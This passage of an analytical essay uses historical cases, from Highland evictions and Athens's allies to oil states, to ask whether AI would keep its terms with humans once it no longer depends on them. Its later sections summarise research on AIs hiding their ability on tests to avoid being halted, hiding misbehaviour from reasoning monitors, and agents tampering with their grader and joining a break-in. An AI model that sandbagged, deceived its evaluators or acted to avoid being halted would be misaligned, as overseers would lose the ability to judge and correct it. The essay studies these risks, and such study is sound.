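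Some landlords worried more about publicity than about stone-throwing. In 1813 the Sutherland family's greatest fear was that somebody would raise its evictions in the House of Commons. After 1816 it forbade its agents to use fire when removing tenants. Fear of outsiders' disapproval made the evictions less brutal but did not stop them.

Crofters gained security in the 1880s, although they were no more useful to their landlords than before. After rent strikes and fights with the police on Skye, the government set up a commission of inquiry. A reform of 1884 gave many crofters the vote, and several of their candidates won seats in Parliament the next year. The Crofters' Holdings Act of 1886 protected crofters from eviction and created a court that could set their rents. Devine partly credits growing public sympathy outside the Highlands.

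The Act came about sixty years after the kelp industry collapsed, too late for most of those who had lost their homes, and it did little for people without land. Later governments settled crofters on former sheep farms, and Hunter finds that by 1930 these governments had largely reversed the clearances in the crofting districts of the north-west. The tenants succeeded because they had gained votes and allies in a state that the landlords had to obey, even though the landlords still did not need them.

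### The allies who paid Athens to build ships

In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, many cities on the islands and coasts of the Aegean Sea asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. Historians call their alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where the members met and kept their treasury. Thucydides, an Athenian general who wrote the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, reports that the allies were independent at first and made decisions at common meetings. Some supplied warships with crews, and others paid money.

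Athens needed those ships, but many of the allies disliked long campaigns away from home. Thucydides says that most of them arranged to pay money instead, which Athens spent on its own navy. When an ally later rebelled, it had neither the ships nor the experience to fight the fleet it had helped pay for. Each city probably chose reasonably, since one more squadron would hardly have changed the balance, but together they gave up what Athens needed from them and the means to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues warn of the same pattern with AI.

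The change took decades. Naxos tried to leave the league in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and ended its independence. Thucydides calls this the first time Athens broke the league's rules by subjugating an ally. Thasos rebelled in 465 in a dispute over trading posts and a mine. It held out into a third year, then had to give up its ships and pull down its walls. In 454 the league's treasury moved to Athens. Plutarch, writing some five centuries later, says that the Athenian leader Pericles answered complaints about how the money was used by pointing out that the allies supplied no horses, ships or soldiers. Pericles argued that Athens owed the allies no account of the money as long as it kept the Persians away.

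By 431 only the islands of Chios and Lesbos still supplied their own ships, and they kept more freedom than the other allies. Three years later Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, rebelled and asked Sparta for help. In Thucydides' account, its envoys said that Athens had left them independent partly because it feared their navy, and that an alliance is secure only when each side is equally afraid of the other.

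Athens defeated Mytilene and voted to kill all its men, but reconsidered the next day. A speaker named Diodotus argued that rebels who expected no mercy would fight to the end, and that Athens would recover a ruined city that could not pay tribute. The assembly narrowly agreed to spare most of the men, though it executed those it held most responsible and took the city's ships and land. Athens's need for its subjects' money helped save lives in Mytilene but did not protect the city's independence.

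The loss of allied ships only partly explains Athens' control over its allies. Athens forced Naxos back into the league within about ten years of the league's founding, probably before most allies had switched from supplying ships to paying money. The founding oaths seem to have had no end date, so Athens could claim to be holding an ally to its word. As the danger from Persia receded, the allies had less reason to stay, so Athens had more reason to use force if it wanted to keep the league together. The loss of ships, which is Thucydides' explanation, accounts best for why the later revolts failed.

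### What the Athenians said at Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent an army to Melos, a small island that had never joined the league, and demanded that it submit. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue, at least part of which he must have composed himself. The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, saying it applies only between parties with equal power to compel each other. Otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

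This is a clear statement of the doctrine that rules require roughly equal power, but Athens had never depended on Melos or been allied with it, so the case doesn't show what happens when a need ends. The Melians' answer is more useful. They argue that Athens should preserve the principle of fair treatment in its own interest, because it might one day lose its empire and need that principle itself. They also warn that neutral cities will see what happens to Melos and turn against Athens. Assadi gives similar reasons why AIs would respect human property.

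The Athenians replied that they were willing to take the risk, and that their own subjects would see mercy as weakness. After a siege, they killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children and sent 500 settlers to take the land.

Twelve years later Athens had lost its fleet and was facing surrender to Sparta. The historian Xenophon writes that its people lay awake, afraid of suffering what they had done to Melos and other cities. The Melians had been right about the danger, but their warning had not deterred Athens when it felt safe. Athens escaped that fate. Some of Sparta's allies wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused, citing what Athens had done for Greece in the war against Persia. The Spartan commander Lysander returned the surviving Melians to their island.

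### From trading permits to tax collection in Bengal

The English East India Company came to Bengal in the 17th century to buy cotton and silk cloth. It needed permission to trade from the Mughal emperors, who ruled most of India, and from their governors in Bengal. The rulers wanted the customs duties and the silver that Europeans brought. Prakash, in *Textile Manufacturing and Trade Without and With Coercion*, describes a balance of power between the two sides. The European companies were much stronger at sea but almost defenceless on land. Both sides therefore tried to settle disputes before they grew.

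Under this arrangement the Company was one merchant among many and paid market prices. Merchants usually gave weavers an advance to buy yarn and support their families. The advance gave the merchant first claim on the cloth, and debt could put a weaver in a merchant's power, but the weaver formally controlled the cloth until handing it over. In 1717 the emperor exempted the Company from customs duties in Bengal in return for 3,000 rupees a year.

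The balance broke down in 1756, when the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in a dispute over its fortifications and its abuse of trading privileges. The following year the Company's troops under Robert Clive defeated him at Plassey with the help of conspirators at his court, and Clive put one of the conspirators on the throne. In 1765, after another war, the emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year in return, but stopped paying within a decade.

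The Company no longer needed the local ruler's permission, and it could now buy cloth with taxes from Bengal instead of silver from Europe. Conditions for producers worsened quickly. By 1762 the new ruler of Bengal was complaining that English traders' agents took goods by force for a quarter of their value. *From Negotiation to Coercion* (2007) finds that compulsion replaced the market system for weavers and the merchants who dealt with them. William Bolts, a former Company employee, wrote in 1772 that its agents paid weavers 15% to 40% less than the market price. Bolts had a grudge because the Company had expelled him from Bengal, but his account fits the wider pattern.

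Yet the Company needed Bengal's weavers more than ever. Its exports from Asia rose from about £690,000 a year in 1758–60 to £1.9 million in 1777–79, when Bengal supplied more than half of them. But the weavers had lost the other buyers who might have paid them more, and a government strong enough to protect them.

Taxpayers fared no better. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps as much as a third. Warren Hastings, who took charge of the Company's government there in 1772, reported that the Company had still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, because officials had "violently kept up" the revenue.

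The end of the Company's dependence on permission was one cause among several. Mughal power had been weakening for fifty years, and Britain was at war with France, whose trading company was a rival in India. Bengali bankers and nobles had their own reasons for removing Siraj ud-Daula. Conquest also let the Company push out competing buyers. Some of these other causes helped end the Company's dependence, so historians can't cleanly separate their effects from the effects of no longer needing permission.

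The Company still depended on the British Parliament, which could renew or withhold its trading monopoly. In 1772 it ran so short of money that it had to ask the government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the occasion to impose the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a supreme court in Calcutta and banned senior officials from trading privately or accepting gifts. In 1784 Parliament put the Company's political decisions under a government board. The House of Commons later impeached Hastings for misrule, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and took over its remaining powers of government in 1858.

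These measures reduced corruption and brought the Company under control, but Parliament answered to British voters, many of whom had interests that conflicted with those of Bengal's people. Parliament did not return control of Bengal's taxes to Bengalis. In the early 19th century, it kept high duties on Indian cloth while British mills sold their cloth in India almost duty-free.

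## Strong parties that stayed bound, and states that live on oil

Cases of evicted tenants, subjugated allies and broken treaties show how a strong party can stop keeping its word, but not how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample. Judging how often also requires cases where weaker parties kept favorable terms without much leverage, and statistics that cover many countries. When a strong party did stay bound, its reason matters as much as the outcome, because only some reasons would apply to AI.

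### Small states beside large ones

Luxembourg has about 680,000 people and roughly a thousand soldiers, and it borders France and Germany. Germany occupied it in both world wars. Since 1945 no neighbour has tried to take it, although doing so would be as easy as before.

Other small states have become safer too. The political scientist Fazal reports in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that from 1816 to 1945 a state lost its independence about once every three years, and that about a quarter of all states died violently. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) finds that such deaths virtually ceased after 1945, and that a state's power is only loosely related to its survival. Buffer states between two rivals were in the most danger, because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer first, and neither could convincingly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia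 and Russia divided up Poland in this way.

Fazal argues in *State Death* that a norm against conquest, backed by the United States, has largely prevented violent takeovers of states. If so, rules can protect small states from much stronger ones. Some governments follow the norm because they want no more land, others because they find conquest unthinkable or fear punishment. Some powerful states think fixed borders make the world safer for them too. The norm took hold just as nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous and growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have seized. Fazal adds that Woodrow Wilson could defend other countries' borders more easily because the United States had already finished its own conquests.

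Trade alone had done little to protect states. In the 18th and 19th centuries, African and Asian states that had signed commercial treaties with powers such as Britain and France were more likely to lose their independence than states where those powers kept embassies and consulates.

Scholars, including Zacher (2001) in *The Territorial Integrity Norm*, agree that countries now use force to change borders less often. They disagree about how much the norm against doing so explains the decline. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take parts of countries remained much more common than earlier studies had suggested. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and tried to occupy a large area. Attackers now more often seize a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hope the other country won't fight for it. Altman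 concludes that governments are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) looks only at the developing world and does not find that sovereign states there have survived better since 1945.

Enforcement also requires someone willing to confront the offender. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Nobody did the same for Ukraine after 2022, and Fazal points out that Russia is far more powerful than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons. In March 2025, RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* described the norm against conquest as crumbling. The United States has itself made threats over Greenland, as the International Bar Association notes in *Greenland crisis to have significant implications for international order*. Small, weak states have stayed safe, but much of their safety has come from the risk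 of a wider war and the protection of a stronger state.

### People who can no longer work

Humans put out of work by AI would be more like pensioners than like small states, which is why Hanson used retirees as an analogy. In the United States, property law does not guarantee retirees their Social Security benefits. Ephram Nestor paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and then retired. In 1956 the government deported him for having been a Communist in the 1930s and stopped his benefits. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he had no property right to them and that Congress could change the benefits it paid.

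Congress has used this power cautiously. In 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out, Congress raised the full retirement age from 65 to 67, but only for people then 45 or younger. It treated existing pensioners much more gently, delaying one annual increase by six months and taxing the benefits of the better-off.

Pensioners still have one strong source of leverage, the vote. In the 2020 presidential election, 76% of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24. Younger voters also have reasons to protect pensions, since most have parents and expect to grow old. Any one of these factors could be enough to protect pensions, so it is hard to say how pensioners would do with only one.

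People with severe disabilities have often had less leverage than pensioners, and under the Nazis they had almost none. Between January 1940 and August 1941, German doctors and officials secretly gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. They selected patients partly by their ability to work, and calculated how much food the killings would save.

On 3 August 1941 the Catholic bishop of Münster, Clemens von Galen, denounced the killings in a sermon. He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, disabled soldiers and everyone who grew old were in danger too. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Historians disagree about how much the sermon mattered, since the programme had already killed about as many people as its planners intended. Staff went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, until the end of the war.

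This is one of the clearest historical cases of fear of precedent. Germans who were still useful to the state saw that they might one day be useless, and their alarm probably made the regime more careful. But it did not save most of the people in danger, and it did nothing for groups that other Germans never expected to join. Few non-Jewish Germans protested in public when the state deported their Jewish neighbours.

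Disabled people have done much better where they can vote and organise. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which banned discrimination in employment and public services, passed the Senate by 91 to 6. Its supporters included disabled veterans and many politicians with disabled relatives.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The best evidence that values can bind a strong party comes from a case where keeping to them was expensive. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape studied Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade because they knew of no costlier example. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic. British colonies used slave labour to produce 55% of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years bribing and forcing other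 countries to give it up.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it 1.78% of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867, and led to about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease. Only 0.14 percentage points went on the navy, diplomacy, legal work and compensation for slave owners. Most of the rest was lost trade, so the estimate depends on how much business Britain would have had if it had kept trading in slaves. The items they list add up to 1.95%, slightly more than their total.

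The direct costs were still substantial. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's output according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At the peak, more than 14% of the navy's fleet was hunting slave ships. The patrols freed nearly 200,000 people, but slavers took an estimated 3.2 million from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*.

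British people knew that abolition would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Kaufmann and Pape trace the movement mainly to Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. Dissenters saw slavery as part of a wider corruption for which God would punish England, so they were trying to save their own country as much as the people it had enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never enough to make a society pay so much.

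The Dissenters were also lucky that the two main parties were often so evenly matched that either could need their support. Their three largest sects included only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s, but Dissenters helped the Whigs win in 1832 and could then demand an end to slavery in the colonies. Parliament voted to end it the next year.

Other scholars give more weight to pressure from outside Parliament. Leon Ablan (2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies that had had revolts. The revolts had made slaves less valuable to their owners, so on this account enslaved people helped to free themselves. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that treaties and the courts that enforced them were essential to ending the trade. These explanations are compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's,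 but they give conscience a smaller role.

British consumers would not pay indefinitely, either. Import duties that favoured sugar grown by free workers cost them at least £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament decided to phase out that advantage, a change that helped slave-grown sugar. It kept the naval patrols, which cost far less, and in 1850 rejected a motion to withdraw the African squadron.

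### Governments that live on oil

Oil allows a broader test, because a government with oil can rely much less on taxing its citizens. Many countries have found oil at different times, so researchers can compare them.

Before oil, the ruler of Kuwait depended on its merchants for much of his revenue. In 1910 several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain over his taxes, and he had to persuade them to return. Jill Crystal's *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) describes how this changed when oil money arrived after the Second World War. The ruler no longer needed the merchants' taxes, and they gave up most of their political influence in return for a share of the new wealth.

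Oil made ordinary Kuwaiti citizens far richer, and the government gave them free schools, free health care and jobs. So a government that does not need its people's money may still treat them generously, but it can also change its mind. The emir suspended Kuwait's elected parliament in May 2024, and his government has since taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, including many women who had gained it through marriage.

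Political scientists call a state like this a rentier state, because it lives on income from property, such as oil fields, instead of taxing what its people produce. According to the rentier-state thesis, such a state has less reason to share power, because citizens who pay little tax make fewer demands and the government can use oil money to buy the loyalty of anyone who might threaten it.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored how democratic each country was from 0 to 10 and examined whether oil exports predicted the score five years later, after allowing for income and other differences. Relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Ross found some support for the tax and patronage explanation. He also found signs that oil states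 spend more on repression, and that oil wealth does less than other kinds of growth to move people into the educated, specialised jobs that tend to go with democracy.

Such comparisons can mislead because oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. A country with a long history of bad government may have few industries, so oil makes up most of its exports, and it may be a dictatorship because of that same history. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using data on 168 countries from as early as 1800 through 2006. They also compared oil producers' political development with that of similar countries without oil. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries less democratic, and in many of their tests it seemed to make them slightly more democratic.

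Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized control of the industry, and from about 1980 oil wealth made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This fits the rentier-state thesis well, since oil should free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But Andersen and Ross chose where to divide the period knowing how the 1970s had turned out, which makes their result less convincing than if they had predicted it.

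The evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies. When Norway began producing oil in 1971, nearly all its men had been able to vote for more than seventy years and its women for almost sixty. It puts the state's oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Ordinary taxes still pay for most of the budget. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large oil income, but its government chose to keep relying on taxpayers and always needed workers.

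### Mass armies and the vote

States have needed their people as soldiers as well as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this reliance pushed states to become more responsive. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth similarly argue in *Forged Through Fire* that elites gave ordinary men the vote when they needed them to fight.

Some countries extended the vote while they were conscripting men. Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners adopted the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote", and nearly all Swedish men gained the vote in 1909. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and to servicemen from the age of 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men too young to vote and sending them to Vietnam.

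But military service did not always bring the vote. Russia began conscripting men of all classes in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Other groups won the vote without serving in any army, as women in New Zealand did in 1893. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a study of suffrage reforms around the world, Adam Przeworski found that governments mostly gave poorer men the vote when they feared unrest. By that account, those men's leverage came more from the damage a conflict would do than from the state's dependence on them.

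Technology later reduced the need for soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) follows 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. Railways let states move and supply huge armies in the 19th century, and precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late 20th. The United States ended its draft in 1973, and no group of citizens lost the vote as a result.

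This is good evidence that a right can outlast one of the needs that helped create it. But governments still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and politicians needed their votes. The Highland tenants also kept their customary terms for a time after their chiefs stopped needing soldiers, but lost those terms when sheep became more profitable.

A ruler who needs fewer soldiers can also treat people worse. Fazal notes that the norm against conquest protected Zaire's borders, so its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, did not need a strong army to defend them. He therefore depended less on his people and was free to concentrate on enriching himself.

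### When the government has obedient AI

Oil revenue replaces taxes, and modern weapons replace some soldiers. AI could replace both taxes and soldiers, along with officials, police and most other workers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would leave a state with little practical reason to look after its citizens, even if every AI fully obeyed the government.

They examine three things that citizens supply to the state. If AI produced most of the wealth, a state could tax AI companies and would have less reason to pay for schools. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, the government would no longer have to worry about angering the communities its police and soldiers now come from. And if AI wrote and interpreted the laws, they might become too complex for people to use without AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI to explain the laws and tell them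 how to carry out their policies.

Drago and Laine, who also compare AI with oil, expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upwards, until even senior managers are unnecessary. They do not think controlling AI would be enough to protect ordinary people. They want AI to spread widely and make people more productive instead of replacing them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a present-day example of obedient AI doing harm because its company's goal is faulty. A recommendation system may do exactly what the company wants by keeping people scrolling, even though they would rather spend the time with friends.

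The simplest remedy would be for governments to tax AI and give everyone an income. Governments now depend on citizens for money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments. Kuwaitis who have lost their citizenship have already faced the loss of state benefits.

Haber and Menaldo's results count against this line of argument because they suggest that governments with oil do not generally become less democratic. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, also counts against it. The countries that lead in AI include long-established democracies, whose voters could decide how to share the gains before they lost their economic importance. Those voters might also have capable AI of their own to warn them of abuses and help them organise.

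The comparison with oil could equally understate the danger. Every oil state has needed soldiers and officials, and many also need foreign workers and foreign protectors. Citizens' own AI would help them only if the government allowed them enough computing power to compete with its systems.

A better reason for hope is that supporting people would take a much smaller share of a larger economy. If US output grew 34-fold, a sum equal to all of today's wages (60% of current output) would be about 1.8% of it, roughly the share of income that Kaufmann and Pape think Britain gave up to fight the slave trade. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in foreign aid without commercial conditions. If governments were only that generous, output would have to grow about 260-fold to cover the same sum. Both growth figures assume that food, land and energy do not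 become more expensive, which they might if AI competed for them.

### Which reasons would work on AI

The reasons that kept strong parties bound would apply differently to human owners of AI and to AI with its own goals.

| Reason for restraint | Where it worked | Human owners of obedient AI | AI with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Slave trade | Yes, if the owners hold them | Only as far as training succeeded |
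| A stronger third party | Small states | While a government can still overpower the owners | Only if other AIs enforce the rule |
| Divisions on the strong side | Slave trade | While rival groups need public support | If some AIs side with humans and others need those AIs |
| Expecting to join the weaker group | Pensioners | Partly, since owners age and have relatives | Only if AIs see obsolete AIs and humans as one group |
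| Low cost | Later enforcement of US treaty rights | Increasingly, as the economy grows | Only if the AI's wants are limited |

The table omits votes because they are a form of leverage. Votes protected pensioners and won Scottish crofters the Act of 1886, but only because the people with power still had to obey the elected government. AI that no longer had to obey the government could ignore an election.

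Of the reasons strong parties stayed bound, the expectation of joining the weaker group applies least well to AI. Healthy workers will probably grow old and may become disabled, so they can see why pensions matter without reasoning about precedents, but no AI will ever become a human. Assadi tries to supply a substitute by arguing that AIs will fear becoming obsolete. However, the murder of disabled people in Germany suggests that fear of joining the weaker group is weak protection even when the danger is easy to imagine.

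Sharing would be a much smaller sacrifice for owners than for AI. A billionaire can want only so many houses, and most people would give up a small part of a vast fortune to keep millions of others from poverty. An AI with open-ended goals would have no such surplus.

The Dissenters could influence Britain without persuading most of the country to share their values, because the parties were competing for their votes. A minority of AIs that cared about people could have similar influence if the other AIs were divided and needed allies. But the Dissenters and the politicians who needed them had grown up separately and wanted different things. If most AIs were copies of a few models, there might be no such minority, and all copies of a model would share any flaw in its values.

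## Whether terms set while AI needs people can bind it later

People now have leverage over AI that they may later lose, so they could try to settle good terms in advance. But they would face the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms because it will soon be able to get better ones.

### A promise the stronger side would break

Political scientists use the commitment problem to explain wars. Fighting is wasteful, so there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that states can still fight if nobody can enforce that division later.

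Suppose humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the fighting destroys a fifth of it. Humans have a 90% chance of winning if the fight happens this year and a 10% chance if it happens next year.

| | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight this year | 144 | 16 |
| They split each year's resources 75 to 25 | 150 | 50 |
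| The AI gives up everything this year, and next year takes only what it could expect from fighting | 128 | 72 |

Both sides prefer the 75 to 25 split to a fight. But next year the AI could expect 72 from fighting (90% of the 80 units that would survive), so humans have no reason to believe it will settle for 25. Humans can count on at most 28 next year. Even if the AI hands over all 100 units this year, humans end up with at most 128 over the two years, which is less than the 144 they can expect from fighting now. So they fight, and 40 units are lost.

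In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides would save by not fighting, so a slow shift in power is safer than a fast one. In the example, the amount the AI can secure by force rises by 56, from 16 to 72, while peace saves only 40. If humans still had a 50% chance of winning next year, the AI could secure only 40 by force. Humans could get as much as 160 by waiting, so they would have no reason to fight.

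Neither side in this story has to be deceived or unusually greedy. Fearon points out that even a declining side that expects no attack may fear the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In 1914 German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, even without attacking Germany. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

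The side that is gaining power can sometimes make its promises more credible by giving up part of its new strength, but concessions by the declining side can make those promises less credible. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. If people gave AI control of chip factories in return for a promise of good treatment, AI could likewise use the factories to press for more.

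### Halting AI to keep today's terms

Mohseni applies this reasoning to AI, but humans' alternative to bargaining is to halt AI development rather than fight. Halting keeps both sides on their current terms. If humans instead let AI become more capable and independent, they must bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the later terms to be worse than the current ones.

Halting AI development can leave both humans and the AI worse off, because a more capable AI could produce enough to benefit everyone. Humans would let development continue if the AI could bind itself to giving them a suitable share of that output later, but without a credible promise they would be right to halt development.

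In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI becomes fifty times as capable between the two periods. Mohseni varied how independent it became and how much bargaining power it gained, and counted how often humans would halt even though a better deal for both sides existed.

| Alignment (α) | Combinations in which humans halt wastefully |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

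Moderate alignment makes the problem worse here because it improves the terms humans already have. At an alignment level of 0.8, the AI leaves humans all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. The percentages depend on the example and are not forecasts.

A device for enforcing the AI's promise would avoid the waste, but it would have to remain effective against an AI that might outthink the device's designers. Mohseni advises building one while humans can still halt development, because the AI would have more influence over any later agreement.

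The model treats humanity as a single party that can stop AI whenever it wants. But a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and the people deciding whether to continue may expect to do well even if most others don't. Similarly, Georgia's settlers gained land in a conflict that cost the United States as a whole a great deal. Humans may therefore be more likely to err by continuing than by stopping.

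### A reason to hide ability

Humans also need to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni finds that the obvious rule, stopping any AI that tests show to be highly capable, gives every capable AI a reason to do badly on the tests.

Suppose an AI will be halted if it reveals its ability, and evaluators catch 70% of attempts to hide it. If the AI values being allowed to continue at 100, hiding gives it a 30% chance of continuing, which it values at 30. It will hide its ability if it weighs the drawbacks of hiding at less than 30. An AI that cares about humans has at least as much reason to hide, because it may expect to do them good if it continues. Evaluators who catch an AI hiding its ability therefore can't infer from this whether it is aligned.

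This result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for humans to keep trusting systems that appear weak. Mohseni notes that people can already make language models deliberately underperform on capability tests. This shows that the behaviour is possible, but not that models would choose it for this reason.

Mohseni recommends basing the decision to halt on more than capability. Evidence of alignment could help, but no one knows how to get it reliably. Evidence that an AI still depends on people might be harder to fake, because an AI can hide a skill more easily than it can hide a robot factory.

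### Helping humans as insurance

Promises would matter less if AI became helpful while it depended on people and stayed helpful afterwards. Lo and Zhao examine this possibility with their model of AI systems that people repair after failures. In the model, behaviour that leads to more copies becomes more common over many cycles of training and deployment, even if the AI doesn't plan or understand the bargain.

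Helping slows an AI's growth in normal times but gets it repaired after a shared failure. An AI that mixes helpful and selfish behaviour can therefore grow faster in the long run than a purely selfish one, much as a business that pays for fire insurance can outlast one that doesn't.

If humans offer repairs but no other rewards, the share of activity that natural selection devotes to helping is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

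or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Here p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of its resources an AI gives up by helping. Humans repair a helpful AI with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their repairs. The last quantity, h, is AI's ability to restore itself, relative to the ability of humans to restore it.

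If failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10% of an AI's resources, the formula gives these results.

| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI's relative ability to restore itself (h) | Share of activity that helps humans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | None |

Selection stops favouring help if humans' accuracy in choosing which systems to repair falls to about 86%, even when AI cannot repair itself. It also stops once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can, even if humans never repair the wrong system. So AI could still need people for most of its repairs and have no incentive to help them.

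Perfect conditions produce only 20% in this example because failures are rare. If engineers halved AI's failure rate, the 20% would fall to 10%.

### How the incentive to help could disappear

AI can pass the limit on self-repair by investing in it. If repairs are 95% accurate and helping uses 10% of resources, each unit spent on helping gives Lo and Zhao's AI 9 times the repair capacity that humans supply to one system. When a unit invested in self-repair yields more than that, selection eliminates helping entirely instead of reducing it gradually.

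Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If the number of AIs grows tenfold and the number of people repairing them stays the same, each AI gets a tenth as much human help, and h rises tenfold. An h of 0.03 would become 0.3, well above the limit. This applies to repairs that take up somebody's time at each machine, but not to a software patch that fixes every copy at once.

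Accuracy could decline if people left the checking to others. Lo and Zhao find that giving careful people some extra benefit does not always prevent this, because careful checking spreads only if enough people already do it. When only a few do, helping is not worthwhile for AI, so the careful people get little in return and their numbers shrink.

In some of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the timing of failures decided the outcome. They let human repair capacity grow with the human population and ran the same starting conditions with 1,000 different sequences of failures. In 52% of the runs, AI became helpful enough to secure lasting human growth within ten human generations. Early failures tended to help because they slowed AI's expansion while humans built up their capacity to repair it.

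For now, humans decide which systems to copy, which gives them more direct control than the ability to withhold repairs. Lo and Zhao ask what happens when that control ends. Suppose that helping leaves an AI with 5% fewer copies each cycle, that AI goes through 50 cycles in each human generation, and that people repair helpful and unhelpful systems alike. Within one human generation, the ratio of fully helpful AIs to wholly selfish ones falls to about 8% of its starting value.

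AIs' helpfulness lasts much longer if people keep favouring it. In three simulated cases, at least 87% of AIs' activity still went to helping during the first generation after control ended. Selection was slowly moving that share towards levels between 20% and 48%, and typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close. Similarly, the old customs of Highland tenants outlived the chiefs' need for soldiers. People could easily mistake such a slow decline for permanent good conduct.

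Harsher control beforehand doesn't necessarily help. Lo and Zhao model a penalty that reduces how many copies a system can make if evaluators judge it unhelpful. In one example with a 10% error rate, genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty leaves selfish systems with an advantage. A larger one favours systems that spend resources on looking helpful, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake.

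Real systems have shown some evidence of the same tendency. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which strong training pressure against misbehaviour visible in models' reasoning led the models to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. They also describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

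Lo and Zhao acknowledge that biological selection is an imperfect guide to what developers will do. A company can retrain an unhelpful model without waiting for a better one to outcompete it, and an AI that can plan could build its own repair systems long before selection would have produced them. The exact thresholds are therefore less useful than the result that dependence rewards good conduct only when people can recognise and respond to it.

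### When monitors can no longer keep up

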